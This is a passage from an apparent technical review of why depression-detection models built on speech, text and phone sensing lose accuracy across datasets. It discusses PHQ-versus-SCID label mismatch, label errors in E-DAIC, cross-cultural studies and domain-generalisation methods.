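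Suppose a model correctly predicts whether each person scores 10 or more on the PHQ-9. If researchers test it against SCID diagnoses, it will make the same errors as the questionnaire. Based on Negeri's figures, its sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy would all be 0.85.

Suppose another model predicts every SCID diagnosis correctly, and researchers test it against PHQ-9 labels. Its sensitivity is the PHQ-9's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people scoring 10 or more who have the diagnosis. Its specificity is the PHQ-9's negative predictive value (NPV), the share of people scoring below 10 who don't have it. Both depend on how common depression is.

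| Share with a diagnosis | Balanced accuracy, perfect PHQ-9 model against diagnoses | Balanced accuracy, perfect diagnosis model against PHQ-9 labels | Macro-F1, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In the middle row, 300 of 1,000 people have a diagnosis. Of these, 255 score 10 or more, as do 105 of the 700 people without a diagnosis, for a total of 360. The diagnosis model's sensitivity is 255/360 = 0.71 and its specificity is 595/640 = 0.93, which average 0.82.

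An imperfect model loses points in proportion. If its mistakes are unrelated to the questionnaire's mistakes among people with the same diagnosis, then

B′ − 0.5 = (PPV + NPV − 1)(B − 0.5)

where B is the model's balanced accuracy against diagnoses and B′ is its balanced accuracy against questionnaire labels. With 30% of people depressed, the multiplier is 0.64, so a score of 0.80 becomes 0.69. The same formula holds for AUROC.

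In practice the loss may be smaller. Someone who plays down their symptoms on a form may also play them down in an interview, so a text model would underestimate their illness just as the questionnaire does. A model trained on questionnaire labels could therefore score above 0.82 on its own corpus by learning how people describe themselves as well as how ill they are.

Participants in the German trial had both a SCID interview and several questionnaires, so the two measures can be compared. In Sadeghi and colleagues' participant table, 20 of 127 people with a SCID diagnosis scored below 10 on the PHQ-8, and 31 of 128 healthy people scored 10 or more. A model that got every SCID diagnosis right would therefore have a balanced accuracy of only 0.80 against the PHQ-8 labels.

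In the same trial, the PHQ-9 agreed with the SCID much better than the PHQ-8 did. Of the 127 depressed people, 19 scored below 10 on the PHQ-9, and only one healthy person scored 10 or above. This is surprising because the two questionnaires differ by a single item. The healthy group averaged 6.0 on the PHQ-8 and 4.3 on the PHQ-9. Adding an item can't lower a total if the other answers stay the same, so people must have answered differently on the two occasions. They filled in the PHQ-8 remotely before the visit and apparently did the PHQ-9 at the laboratory. Their symptoms may have changed in between, or they may have answered more carefully with staff nearby. The researchers may also have used the PHQ-9 to help choose the healthy group, which would make the agreement look better than it is.

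### The label errors in E-DAIC

E-DAIC's yes-or-no labels miss 20 people who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Sadeghi's table of participants shows how severe their symptoms were:

| PHQ-8 total | Labelled healthy | Labelled depressed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 189 | 0 |
| 10–14 | 18 | 25 |
| 15–19 | 2 | 31 |
| 20–24 | 0 | 10 |
| All | 209 | 66 |

Counting these 20 people as depressed raises the number of depressed participants from 66 to 86, as in Ishikawa and Duke's audit. A higher cutoff can't explain the labels, because 25 people who scored 10 to 14 are labelled depressed, while two who scored 15 or more are labelled healthy. Random typing errors are also an unlikely explanation, since they would have put some low scorers in the depressed group too.

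*Leveraging Audio and Text Modalities in Mental Health* (Ali, Fouda and colleagues, 2024) lists the ID numbers of the 20 people. Fifteen took part in human-controlled sessions (IDs below 500) and five in automatic sessions (IDs above 600). *Leveraging Embedding Techniques in Multimodal Machine Learning for Mental Illness Assessment* (2025) repeats the list but gives the corrected class sizes the wrong way round, as 189 depressed people and 86 healthy ones. Watawana and colleagues corrected mislabelled participants before training their models.

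The errors may have arisen when USC ICT put together the extended corpus. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reports one contradictory label in its discovery group and five in its confirmation group. In the discovery group, 142 people had scores for individual PHQ-8 items, the same number as in DAIC-WOZ's training and validation sets combined. If the discovery group came from DAIC-WOZ and the confirmation group from E-DAIC's automatic sessions, most of the 15 people from human-controlled sessions are labelled correctly in DAIC-WOZ and wrongly in E-DAIC.

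A model that perfectly predicted who scored 10 or more would have an F1 against the distributed labels of 132/152 = 0.87 for the depressed class and 378/398 = 0.95 for the healthy class, giving a macro-F1 of 0.91. That 0.09 shortfall is large compared with the improvements that papers on E-DAIC often report. Researchers can easily fix the labels by recalculating them from the totals. They also need to report which labels they used, since results based on 66 depressed people aren't comparable with results based on 86.

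Recalculating the labels doesn't show whether participants' questionnaire answers match what they said in the interview. *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) re-rated the PHQ-8 symptoms of DAIC-WOZ participants using evidence from their interviews. The new totals correlated with the old ones at 0.985, and only 6 of 189 people would have changed label. But the re-rating used the participants' own answers as a reference, so it is not an independent check.

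### Whether an answer means the same in every group

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if equally depressed people give the same answers on average, whatever group they belong to. A simple model of the answer to item j is

xⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼθ + εⱼ

where θ is the severity of the person's depression, λⱼ is how strongly the answer rises with severity, τⱼ is the average answer when θ is zero, and εⱼ is noise. To compare totals between groups, researchers need λⱼ and τⱼ to be the same in each group. If only λⱼ is the same, they can still compare how answers relate to severity, but a given total may mean different things.

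Concept shift would occur if, for example, equally depressed people in a second country scored half a point higher on each of the four questions about sleep, tiredness, appetite and concentration, perhaps because they worked longer hours. Their totals would be 2 points higher, so a cutoff of 10 there would select people who would score about 8 in the first country.

Researchers need answers to individual items from both groups to test invariance directly. Studies that compare the PHQ-9 with interviews in a single country give only indirect evidence. *Validity of the Spanish-Language Patient Health Questionnaires 2 and 9* found that the best cutoff ranged from 5 to 12 across eight studies, although the pooled sensitivity of 0.86 and specificity of 0.80 were close to Negeri's figures. *Criterion-related validity and reliability of the Urdu version* reports that about a third of 1,731 pregnant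 women in Pakistan scored 10 or more, while 26% had depression according to the SCID. Disagreement was greatest among women who scored 10 to 14.

In Botswana, a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 detected only 69% of depressed patients in primary care, according to *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression*. Culture or translation may explain the low figure, but so may the diagnostic interview the researchers used, the MINI. Negeri and colleagues found that sensitivity was typically 11 percentage points lower against the MINI than against semi-structured interviews, which would turn 85% into 74%. The Botswana percentages imply about 105 depressed patients, so the 69% result is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 60% to 77%. The choice of interview could therefore account for most of the gap between 69% and 85%. Even with 100 studies, Negeri's team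 had too few to compare languages or countries.

A test of invariance covers only the questions on the scale. In *Refining Black men’s depression measurement using participatory approaches*, Black men named social pressures as part of depression, but none of the scales the researchers examined included these pressures.

### Ways to align the labels

The simplest option is to use the same cutoff in every dataset. Pattanayak and colleagues labelled people as depressed if they scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8 in E-DAIC or on the PHQ-9 in MODMA. This gave 23 depressed and 29 healthy people in MODMA, the same numbers as the psychiatrists' diagnoses, so it probably changed few labels there. The two questionnaires aren't quite equivalent, because the PHQ-9 adds an item on suicidal thoughts. Someone with 9 points on the first eight items reaches 10 by reporting such thoughts on several days. Researchers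 can drop the ninth item if the dataset includes item scores. A shared cutoff makes no sense for scales with different items and ranges.

Another easy option is to convert each score to a percentage of the maximum, as Richter and colleagues did. This assumes that 40% on one scale means the same as 40% on another. The German trial allows a test of this assumption because the same people completed several scales. The percentages below come from the group averages in Sadeghi's table.

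| Scale | Depressed group | Healthy group | Usual cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 | 59% | 25% | 42% |
| PHQ-9 | 54% | 16% | 37% |
| CES-D | 47% | 17% | 27% |
| HAMD-17 | 31% | 9% | 15%, 33% or 46% |

The last row gives the three cutoffs that Ishikawa and Duke used for PDCH. The depressed group's average on the Hamilton scale is only 6 points above the healthy group's average on the PHQ-8. A model trained on PHQ-8 percentages would therefore seem to overestimate severity in a corpus labelled with the Hamilton scale, even if it measured depression perfectly.

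Linking avoids this by using people who completed both scales to work out which scores correspond. The simplest version matches means and standard deviations:

h = μ_H + (σ_H/σ_P)(p − μ_P)

where p is a PHQ-8 score, h is the matching Hamilton score, and μ and σ are each scale's mean and standard deviation. In the German trial, pooling the two groups gives means of about 10.1 for the PHQ-8 and 10.5 for the Hamilton scale, with standard deviations of about 5.9 and 7.7. A PHQ-8 score of 10 then corresponds to a Hamilton score of about 10, whereas the percentage method would make it 22. The linked value is rough, because half of the people in this sample were depressed by design and they completed the PHQ-8 before the visit.

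In latent-trait linking, researchers estimate how the probability of each answer to an item changes with severity θ, then place people from both corpora on the same θ scale. This accounts for the fact that some items indicate more severe depression than others. The method requires item scores and either shared items or a group of people who completed both instruments. It fails if equally depressed people in the two groups tend to answer the linking items differently, and it can't add information about a symptom that one instrument leaves out.

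A team can give some participants in the new corpus the interview used for the original labels, then estimate how often the two labels agree. This is the most direct method and the most expensive, because it needs trained clinicians. The interviews must take place within about two weeks of the recording, before people's symptoms change, so it is too late to do this for E-DAIC. A small subsample gives only a rough estimate. With 50 depressed people, an estimated sensitivity of 0.85 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.73 to 0.92. Interviewing a larger share of people near the cutoff helps resolve doubtful labels, but researchers then have to weight the results to represent the whole corpus.

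### Why matched labels did not consistently help

Sadeghi and colleagues tested whether using the same cutoff for both datasets improved transfer between the German trial and E-DAIC. They first used SCID diagnoses for the German participants and a PHQ-8 cutoff of 10 for E-DAIC, then used the PHQ-8 cutoff for both. In 21 cross-corpus comparisons, AUROC was higher with the matched labels in ten, lower in ten and the same in one. For models trained on all the German participants, the best AUROC on E-DAIC was 0.69 with matched labels and 0.70 without.

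They suggest that the SCID's greater reliability partly makes up for the mismatch. This is plausible, given that 31 healthy people in the trial scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Switching to the PHQ-8 made the German labels nominally more like E-DAIC's, but probably less accurate.

A meta-analysis, *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), seems to support the idea that clinicians' labels are better. It found an average correlation between predictions and labels of 0.69 for models that used clinicians' diagnoses and 0.50 for models that used self-report. But it compared only 15 models, and they differed in other ways. Five of the eight models with clinicians' labels used deep learning, compared with one of the seven with self-report labels. All seven models that analysed transcribed speech had clinicians' labels. The higher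 correlation may therefore come from the models or the texts.

The labels in Sadeghi's matched test also didn't fully match. The published counts suggest that the team used E-DAIC's distributed labels, which mark 20 people with high scores as healthy. At least 15 of those people must be in the training and development sets, because the official test set has only automatic sessions. These two sets have just 49 people labelled depressed, so the labelling errors removed a substantial share of the depressed examples the E-DAIC models could learn from.

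Small test groups add more uncertainty. When the team tested E-DAIC models on the German trial, the choice of German labels affected only how it scored the predictions. In the group that made facial expressions in response to positive statements, AUROC fell from 1.00 with SCID labels to 0.78 with PHQ-8 labels. The macro-F1 scores of 0.33 and 0.25 are consistent with the model classifying all 12 people in a test group as healthy, when six were healthy according to the SCID and four according to the PHQ-8. If so, relabelling two people could account for the whole drop, since an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the model correctly ranked 25 of the 32 possible pairs of one healthy and one ill person.

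The same data would allow a larger comparison. The E-DAIC models were not trained on data from any of the 251 German participants with usable video, so researchers could test those models on all 251 instead of a fifth of them. They could then score the same predictions against the SCID, the PHQ-8 and the PHQ-9, so that only the labels differed.

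## Differences in culture, language and patient group

Two datasets can be collected with the same type of microphone, task and questionnaire and still contain different kinds of people. Papers often attribute the resulting loss of accuracy to "culture", which can mean at least four things.

| What differs | Example | Resulting shift |
|---|---|---|
| Language and its sound system | Pitch distinguishes words in Mandarin and Cantonese | Covariate shift, plus concept shift if a pitch range that is flat in one language is normal in the other |
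| Norms of emotional expression | Healthy people smile less in one country | Concept shift |
| Ways of reporting distress | Equally ill people tick milder answers | Concept shift, through the label |
| Who gets recruited | More women, more severe cases, other illnesses | Covariate and prevalence shift, plus concept shift if another illness causes the same signs |

Suppose that in one country healthy people smile ten times in an interview on average and depressed people six times, while in another country the averages are six and two. Someone who smiles six times is probably depressed in the first country and healthy in the second. Subtracting each country's average from its smile counts solves this if the same share of people is ill in both samples. Subtraction doesn't help if the link between smiling and depression is weaker in the second country, or reversed.

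The link between a behaviour and a mood or diagnosis can reverse from one country or language to another. Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, asked students in eight countries about their mood many times a day. In the UK, students were alone for 87% of their negative reports and 68% of their positive ones. In China and Denmark, they were alone for a larger share of their positive reports than of their negative ones. The pandemic may have affected this pattern, since the data come from autumn 2020. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of speech prosodic differences in autism*, Lau, Patel and colleagues (2022) report that studies have repeatedly found a wider pitch range in autistic speakers of English, while studies in Thai and Japanese found a narrower one.

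### American, Australian and German voices

*Cross-Cultural Depression Recognition from Vocal Biomarkers* (Alghowinem, Goecke and colleagues, 2016) compared corpora of 60 Australians who answered open questions, 38 Americans who had a clinical interview, and 32 Germans who told stories to a computer. Half of each group was severely depressed.

The team took 84 measurements of pitch, loudness, voice quality and the sound spectrum every 10 milliseconds and summarised them in 504 statistics per person. To reduce differences between recordings, they first rescaled each measurement using the speaker's own mean and standard deviation. This removes differences in loudness caused by microphones, but also those between speakers' voices. It also gives all speakers the same spread of pitch, so a model can no longer detect the narrow pitch range that often accompanies depression. The team then rescaled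 each statistic using its minimum and maximum in each corpus, including the test corpus, so the models weren't strictly frozen.

| Training corpora | People tested | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | Australian | 83.3% |
| American | American | 81.6% |
| German | German | 96.9% |
| All three | One person at a time, from any corpus | 74.6% |
| Australian | American and German | 50.0% |
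| American | Australian and German | 52.2% |
| German | Australian and American | 39.8% |
| Australian and German | American | 55.3% |
| Australian and American | German | 50.0% |
| American and German | Australian | 58.3% |

Alghowinem's team concluded from the pooled results that their method could recognise depression despite differences in language, recording environment and culture. But when they left out one person, the model still trained on everyone else in that person's corpus, so this was internal validation on a mixed dataset. When they left out a whole corpus, accuracy was 50% to 58%, which is not clearly above chance with so few people. Their advice to train on varied data may be right, but the pooled result doesn't show that a model trained this way would work in a fourth country.

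A model can fail on a new dataset even when the language stays the same. The Australian model probably failed on the Americans, who also spoke English. If it had been about 82% accurate on them and no better than chance on the Germans, it would have scored about 67% on the two groups together, but it scored 50%.

The way participants were recruited made the internal tests easy. In the German corpus, the depressed group scored 30 to 45 on the Beck inventory and the comparison group scored 0 to 3. Nobody scored from 4 to 29, the range where many of the people a clinic assesses would fall.

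### English and Mandarin

Pattanayak and colleagues designed CLeaD, a method meant to represent depressed people with similar features whatever language they speak. In their test on ten Mandarin speakers from MODMA, a version trained only on English identified one of the five who were depressed.

The change of language may not explain the poor results, because models trained on Mandarin did little better on the same ten people. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.54 and CLeaD 0.59, compared with 0.79 and 0.78 for models trained and tested on English. Because the models trained on Mandarin also performed poorly, the test can't show how much the change of language reduced accuracy.

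The paper's main Mandarin result uses all 52 MODMA speakers, leaving out one at a time. CLeaD reached an F1 of 0.640 for the depressed class, against 0.622 for the same network without the alignment step. This does not appear to test transfer, since each model seems to have trained on the other Mandarin speakers. Both scores are close to the 0.613 a model would get by labelling all 52 people depressed. A linear classifier without alignment reached 0.762.

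Pattanayak's team also reports that a larger speech model helped in English but did worse in Mandarin. They suggest that the larger model had specialised more in English, the language of its original training data. When CLeaD was trained on both languages, the intervals for F1 on the ten Mandarin speakers were 0.46 to 0.51 with the smaller model and 0.18 to 0.24 with the larger one. These intervals are far too narrow for ten people, so the team probably resampled segments instead of speakers. In the test with 52 speakers, the larger model did better with two of the four classifiers and worse with the other two. Testing the claim that larger models transfer worse therefore requires more speakers.

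### Pitch and rhythm in a tone language

Mandarin may cause trouble partly because its speakers use pitch to distinguish words, which could hide the flat intonation of depression. Lau's study of autism tests a similar idea in Cantonese, where the syllable "ji" means "to cure" at a high pitch and "two" at a low one. English and Cantonese speakers told the story of the same wordless picture book, and the researchers confirmed every autism diagnosis with the same instrument. They trained one set of models on rhythm, measured from the rise and fall of loudness, and another on pitch.

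| Speakers | AUROC, rhythm | AUROC, pitch |
|---|---|---|
| English (33 autistic, 33 not) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Cantonese (24 autistic, 24 not) | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Both pooled | 0.89 | 0.56 |

Lau and colleagues conclude that differences in rhythm are common to both languages, while differences in pitch depend on the language. The rhythm result is impressive, but they did not train a model on one language and test it on the other. With 8,640 rhythm measurements per person, a model trained on both languages together might learn a separate pattern for each.

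The evidence on pitch is weaker. The gap between 0.70 and 0.62 could easily be due to chance with groups this small. Sex could also explain the English result, since 29 of the 33 autistic English speakers were male, compared with 15 of the 33 others. A model that labelled every male speaker autistic would have an AUROC of (29/33 + 18/33)/2 = 0.71, slightly higher than the pitch model's. The Cantonese groups had similar sex ratios, so sex would have been almost useless as a cue there. Lau's team reports that a follow-up analysis ruled out age and sex as explanations. Repeating the English test with equal numbers of each sex would be more convincing.

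The significance test for pitch in Cantonese gave p = 0.507, which would normally mean that about half of the runs with shuffled labels scored 0.62 or more. Shuffled labels should average about 0.5, so the procedure may inflate all of these scores somewhat.

### A benchmark in five languages

In *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied one procedure, called FEND, to 13 datasets on depression, autism and Alzheimer's disease in English, Chinese, Greek, French and Dutch. They used large pretrained models, without further training, to turn speech and transcripts into features, then trained small classifiers on those features. Models trained on English datasets transferred well, with weighted F1 scores mostly above 70% to 80%. Models trained on mixed-language data did poorly where the language differed, and models trained on the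 MODMA dataset did poorly everywhere. Transfer between the French and Dutch autism datasets was so poor that the team left it out of its chart.

The good scores are less impressive than they look, because a transferred model could reach a weighted F1 in the 70s without detecting anyone. In FEND's results, models with a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, no better than chance, have a weighted F1 of 69% on E-DAIC and 80% on EATD, a Chinese depression dataset.

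Like DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, two of the English Alzheimer's datasets overlap, because the ADReSS recordings come from the Pitt corpus. Unless Dong's team removed the shared participants, training a model on one and testing it on the other isn't external validation. Even without shared participants, Pitt's background noise could carry over to ADReSS.

The clearest test of language in FEND is ADReSS-M, where nearly all the training data are English and all 46 test participants speak Greek. Dong and colleagues emphasise that E5-Large, a text model trained mainly on English, classified 29 of them correctly (63.0%), while its multilingual version classified 34 correctly (73.9%). The smaller English model, E5-Base, classified 32 correctly, and another multilingual model classified 29. Knowing the target language should help a text model, but 46 participants are too few to show by how much.

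### Other illnesses and other demographics

A new group of patients may have a second illness that changes their speech. Multiple sclerosis, for example, can slow speech, make the voice harsh and cause sudden breaks in pitch. Depression also slows speech, so a model trained on people without multiple sclerosis may mistake the effects of that disease for depression. This is concept shift, because slow speech in the new group often goes with the label "healthy".

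Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*, trained models on 135 people from DAIC-WOZ and tested them on 44 others from that corpus and on 50 German speakers with multiple sclerosis. They report a balanced accuracy of 66%, rising to 74% when they kept only the features most strongly related to depression. The best model used a single feature, valence, an estimate of how positive a voice sounds. They describe the results as moderate generalisability.

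Those figures cover more than the patients with multiple sclerosis. Only four of the 50 patients counted as depressed, so sensitivity among them could only be a multiple of 25%. The published sensitivity of 76% fits a model that identified 13 of 17 depressed people, and 17 is the total when those four are added to the 13 in the DAIC-WOZ test set.

Subtracting the separate DAIC-WOZ results from the combined results gives a rough estimate of how the models performed in people with multiple sclerosis. In DAIC-WOZ, a valence model of the same type identified all 13 depressed people and correctly classified 18 of the 31 others as not depressed. In the combined test, it was right about 13 of 17 depressed people and 55 of 77 others. If both sets of results come from the same trained model, it identified none of the four depressed patients with multiple sclerosis and correctly classified 37 of the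 other 46 people, for a balanced accuracy of 0.40. Another model, which used three emotion scores, shows the same pattern, identifying 11 of 13 depressed people in DAIC-WOZ and 11 of 17 overall. These estimates are uncertain because some of the paper's other results can't come from one model tested twice. Still, the paper offers little evidence that the best models work in people with multiple sclerosis.

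The study also can't show that multiple sclerosis caused any failure. The patients had little disability, so the disease may have affected their speech only slightly. Some took antidepressants, which may have changed their mood and speech. They also spoke a different language, described the weather or a neutral memory instead of answering an interviewer, and filled in the Beck inventory instead of the PHQ-8. Gonzalez-Machorro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of language, recording conditions and illness. They left out the 20 people in their dataset who don't have multiple sclerosis. Testing the model on these people would help show whether its false alarms come from the illness or from the change of language and setting.

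Who is in the sample can matter just as much within one country. Meegahapola and colleagues describe American research by Muller and others in which a technique for detecting depression from phone location data, which had reached an AUROC of 0.82 in students, reached only 0.57 in a nationwide sample. One possible reason is that students at one university have similar routines, so missing a day on campus is informative. In a national sample, someone who stays at home may be depressed, retired or working remotely. Sex can also have a large effect, as Dumpala's team found when it trained a speech model on women and tested it on men from the same corpus.

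### One app in eight countries

Meegahapola's study avoids many of these problems by using the same Android app and protocol in every country. It collected about 330,000 mood reports from 678 students in China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and the UK. The models used 105 features from the ten minutes around each report, including movement, app use and Wi-Fi signals, to predict whether the student's mood at that moment was negative, which is different from diagnosing depression.

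| People tested | AUROC, same country | AUROC, trained in one other country |
|---|---|---|
| New to the model | 0.51 on average | 0.46 to 0.55 |
| Half of their reports used in training | 0.78 to 0.98 | 0.66 to 0.73 |

Each figure for other countries is a model's average result across the seven countries where the team tested it. Meegahapola and colleagues conclude that the models don't generalise well to new countries. For new people, however, the models were already at chance in their own country, so they had no predictive performance to lose in another. Training on seven countries and testing on the eighth didn't help, with AUROCs from 0.41 to 0.56.

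The drop in the second row may have little to do with how mood appears in different countries. Students received a mood question every 30 to 60 minutes, and the team split each person's reports into training and test sets by mood label, not by date. A test report could therefore come within an hour of a training report from the same person, in the same mood and on the same Wi-Fi network. Since the models couldn't predict the mood of new people at all, the high scores probably come from recognising individuals and moments. Adding data from another country might make that recognition harder.

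One result hinted at a regional effect. When the Italian model also had data from the people tested, it reached 0.76 in Denmark and 0.78 in the UK, but no more than 0.70 elsewhere. The team suggests that daily routines are similar in the three European countries. It also warns that several countries had few participants, and that country isn't the same as culture, since the London university had many international students.

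### Separating culture from everything else

Most of these comparisons changed several things at once, so they can't show how much of a loss is due to culture.

| Comparison | Language | Task | Equipment | Labelling instrument | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alghowinem and colleagues | Changed for German | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Pattanayak and colleagues | Changed | Changed | Changed | Nearly the same | Changed |
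| Gonzalez-Machorro and colleagues | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Lau and colleagues | Changed | Same | Different sites | Same | Different sex ratios |
| Meegahapola and colleagues | Changed | Same | Same app, different phones | Same question, translated | Students everywhere |

To isolate the effect of country, researchers would need to recruit ill and healthy people in two countries, use the same protocol, device and diagnostic interview in both, and match the groups for age, sex and severity. They would also need two sites in at least one country, because a model can lose accuracy at a new hospital even in the same country.

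Suppose researchers test three models on the same patients at a hospital in Madrid. A model trained on other patients at that hospital has an AUROC of 0.75, one trained at a second Spanish hospital has 0.70, and one trained in Japan has 0.62. About 0.05 of the loss comes with any change of site, and a further 0.08 with the change of country. If the test includes 100 ill and 100 healthy people, each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.07 either way. Testing all the models on the same people makes the estimated differences somewhat more precise, but a reliable answer would still need a larger study.

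This design would still mix the effects of language and norms of expression. Bilingual speakers could help separate them. Each person would answer similar questions in both languages on the same day, in random order, with the same microphone. Their health and label would stay the same, so the researchers could compare a frozen model's scores on the two recordings. If everyone's score rises in the second language, the threshold needs to change. If the speakers' ranking changes too, the model is using features that the language affects.

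Bilingual people may speak more slowly and pause more in their weaker language, which a model could mistake for depression, so participants should be equally fluent in both. Some may also express emotion differently in each language. Researchers could study norms of expression with less interference from language by using the same protocol in two countries that share a language, such as Australia and the United States.

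## Adapting a model so that it transfers

When a model does badly at a new clinic, its developers can try to adapt it. Their options depend mainly on what data the clinic can supply. Recordings are fairly easy to collect, but each diagnosis takes a clinician's time.

| What the new clinic supplies | Remedies | What they can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Training on several corpora, normalisation, domain generalisation | Reliance on cues that vary between the training corpora |
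| Recordings without labels | Feature alignment, adversarial adaptation, estimating prevalence | Covariate shift or prevalence shift, but rarely both together |
| Recordings with labels | New threshold, recalibration, fine-tuning, personal models | Any shift, though a lost ranking takes far more labels to repair than a misplaced threshold |

### Training without data from the clinic

A team that has no data from the clinic can still train on several corpora instead of one. A shortcut that works in only one corpus causes errors in the others, so the model should rely on it less. But the model may learn to recognise the corpus instead. Suppose a team pools the English corpus E-DAIC, where 86 of 275 people are depressed, with the Italian corpus ANDROIDS, where 64 of 118 are. A model that called every Italian speaker depressed and every English speaker healthy would have a balanced accuracy of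 0.60 on the pooled data. Drawing the same share of depressed people from each corpus removes this cue, but the model can still learn a separate shortcut for each one. Pooling also did not improve average accuracy in the schizophrenia trials.

Domain generalisation covers methods that try to make a model ignore such differences, using only the training data. A domain can be a corpus, a hospital or a single person. In adversarial training, a network with weights θ turns each recording into features. One classifier, with weights φ, predicts depression from those features, and another, with weights ψ, predicts the domain. Training looks for

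min over θ and φ, max over ψ, of L_dep(θ, φ) − λL_dom(θ, ψ)

where L_dep and L_dom are the two classifiers' errors and λ sets how much the domain matters. The domain classifier adjusts ψ to reduce its own error, while the feature network adjusts θ to increase that error and reduce the error on depression. If this works, the features say little about the domain but still predict the illness.

In *Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection*, Tabaraei, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2026) applied this method to the ANDROIDS interviews, treating each speaker as a domain. No speaker appeared in both the training and test sets of a fold, and training used no labels from the test speakers. Accuracy rose from 90.7% to 93.2%, or about three more people classified correctly out of 116, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They chose the features and segment length from 36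 combinations, apparently by their scores on the same five folds, so both figures are probably somewhat high. They didn't test on any other corpus, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

All of a speaker's segments have the same label, so the speaker's identity determines the label. Features with no information about who is speaking would therefore have none about depression either. Treating each speaker as a domain can help only if it removes just part of the information about identity, which may be why adversarial training gave mixed results in the earlier experiments on speaker overlap.

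### Eighteen algorithms on four years of phone data

Phone data have provided a much larger test of these methods. In *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) followed students at an American university for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. The four yearly datasets have 155, 218, 137 and 195 participants, which makes 705 person-years from 497 people, because some students took part more than once. An app logged location, screen use, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices, and a Fitbit recorded steps and sleep. The models used four weeks of data to predict whether a student reported at least mild symptoms on a four-question scale that covers anxiety as well as depression. Nearly half of the weekly reports met that threshold.

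The team compared 18 algorithms: nine published depression detectors, eight general methods for domain generalisation, and its own method, Reorder. Reorder cuts the four weeks into ten pieces and shuffles them. The network has to learn both to predict depression and to identify which of 200 possible shuffles it received. Identifying the shuffle should require some knowledge of how one day's behaviour leads to the next, which may be similar for everyone.

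The table gives balanced accuracy for Reorder and some of the other methods. In the COVID test, the team trained on data from 2018 and 2019 and tested on data from 2020 and 2021, then did the reverse.

| Algorithm | Same people, later weeks | One year left out | Before and after COVID | Same people, other years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder | 0.626 | 0.547 | 0.525 | 0.573 |
| Same type of network, ordinary training | 0.568 | 0.510 | 0.514 | 0.534 |
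| Adversarial, each year a domain | 0.526 | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.482 |
| Adversarial, each person a domain | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.486 |
| Detector using behaviour rules | 0.691 | 0.502 | 0.519 | 0.494 |
| Detector combining a model for each sensor | 0.649 | 0.536 | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| Detector using location and screen time | 0.557 | 0.536 | 0.519 | 0.565 |

Several algorithms had more than one version, making 25 in total. All 25 scored between 0.498 and 0.547 in the test with one year left out. Reorder scored highest in that test and in the test on the same people in other years, but not in the COVID test.

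The paper's introduction gives Reorder's advantage over guessing as 15.9%, and its results section gives 9.7% for the three tests across datasets. Both figures are relative gains. Reorder averaged 0.548 in those three tests, less than five percentage points above chance. At a balanced accuracy of 0.547, a model that detected 55% of the students with symptoms would also flag about 46% of those without.

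The behaviour-rules detector's score fell the most, from 0.691 to 0.502. The higher score came from a test where the detector had already trained on earlier weeks from the same students, so the drop reflects the change of people as well as the change of year. Even the test with one year left out may be a little easy, because Xu and colleagues don't mention removing returning students from the training data, and 208 of the 705 person-years come from repeat participation.

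The underlying signal was also weak. Short sleep and frequent phone unlocking at night were associated with higher depression scores in all four years, but these correlations, among the strongest, were only slightly above 0.1. Correlations this small can be too weak to classify individuals even when they hold in every dataset.

### Two universities

*GLOBEM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by much the same team, covered two universities in 2018 and 2019, with 534 students and 618 person-years. It shares one university's data with the four-year study, so the two aren't independent. With one dataset left out of training, Reorder had the best AUROC, at 0.575 compared with 0.541 for the next best, and a balanced accuracy of 0.552. Both adversarial versions had a balanced accuracy of 0.499 or 0.500 on every dataset, as if they had given everyone, or nearly everyone, the same answer.

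This study also tested the older detectors on new people from the same dataset. The best of them averaged 0.588 there and 0.520 on a dataset left out of training. Moving to another dataset could therefore lower a model's score by about 0.07, but the score was already low because new people were hard to classify even within the same dataset.

The best AUROC was 0.531 when the team trained at one university and tested at the other, 0.542 when it trained on one year and tested on the other, and 0.616 when it tested the same students a year later. The team concludes that differences between people matter more than differences between years. Another possible explanation for the higher score is that the model recognised some returning students and repeated their label from the year before. Students who report symptoms one year may often report them the next, and a simple classifier given ten examples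 per student matched new data to the right student, out of 534, 87% of the time. Comparing the model with a baseline that repeats last year's label would test this.

The team also tried normalisation, which rescales each feature using the person's own data:

x′ = (x − median)/(95th percentile − 5th percentile)

Before normalisation, a classifier trained on 50 students correctly identified which of the four datasets new data came from 96.8% of the time. After normalisation, this fell to 67.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Normalisation removed many of the differences between datasets, but enough remained for the classifier to do much better than guessing.

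*TimeSRL* (2026) has a language model describe the sensor data in words and then predict the outcome from the description alone. A description such as "sleeping less than usual" may mean the same thing on two phones whose raw readings differ. The method still depends on sleeping less being associated with depression in both datasets.

### Using recordings without labels

If the clinic can supply recordings, a team can try to make their features resemble those of the training corpus. One method compares covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Training then adds the penalty

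‖C_S − C_T‖²

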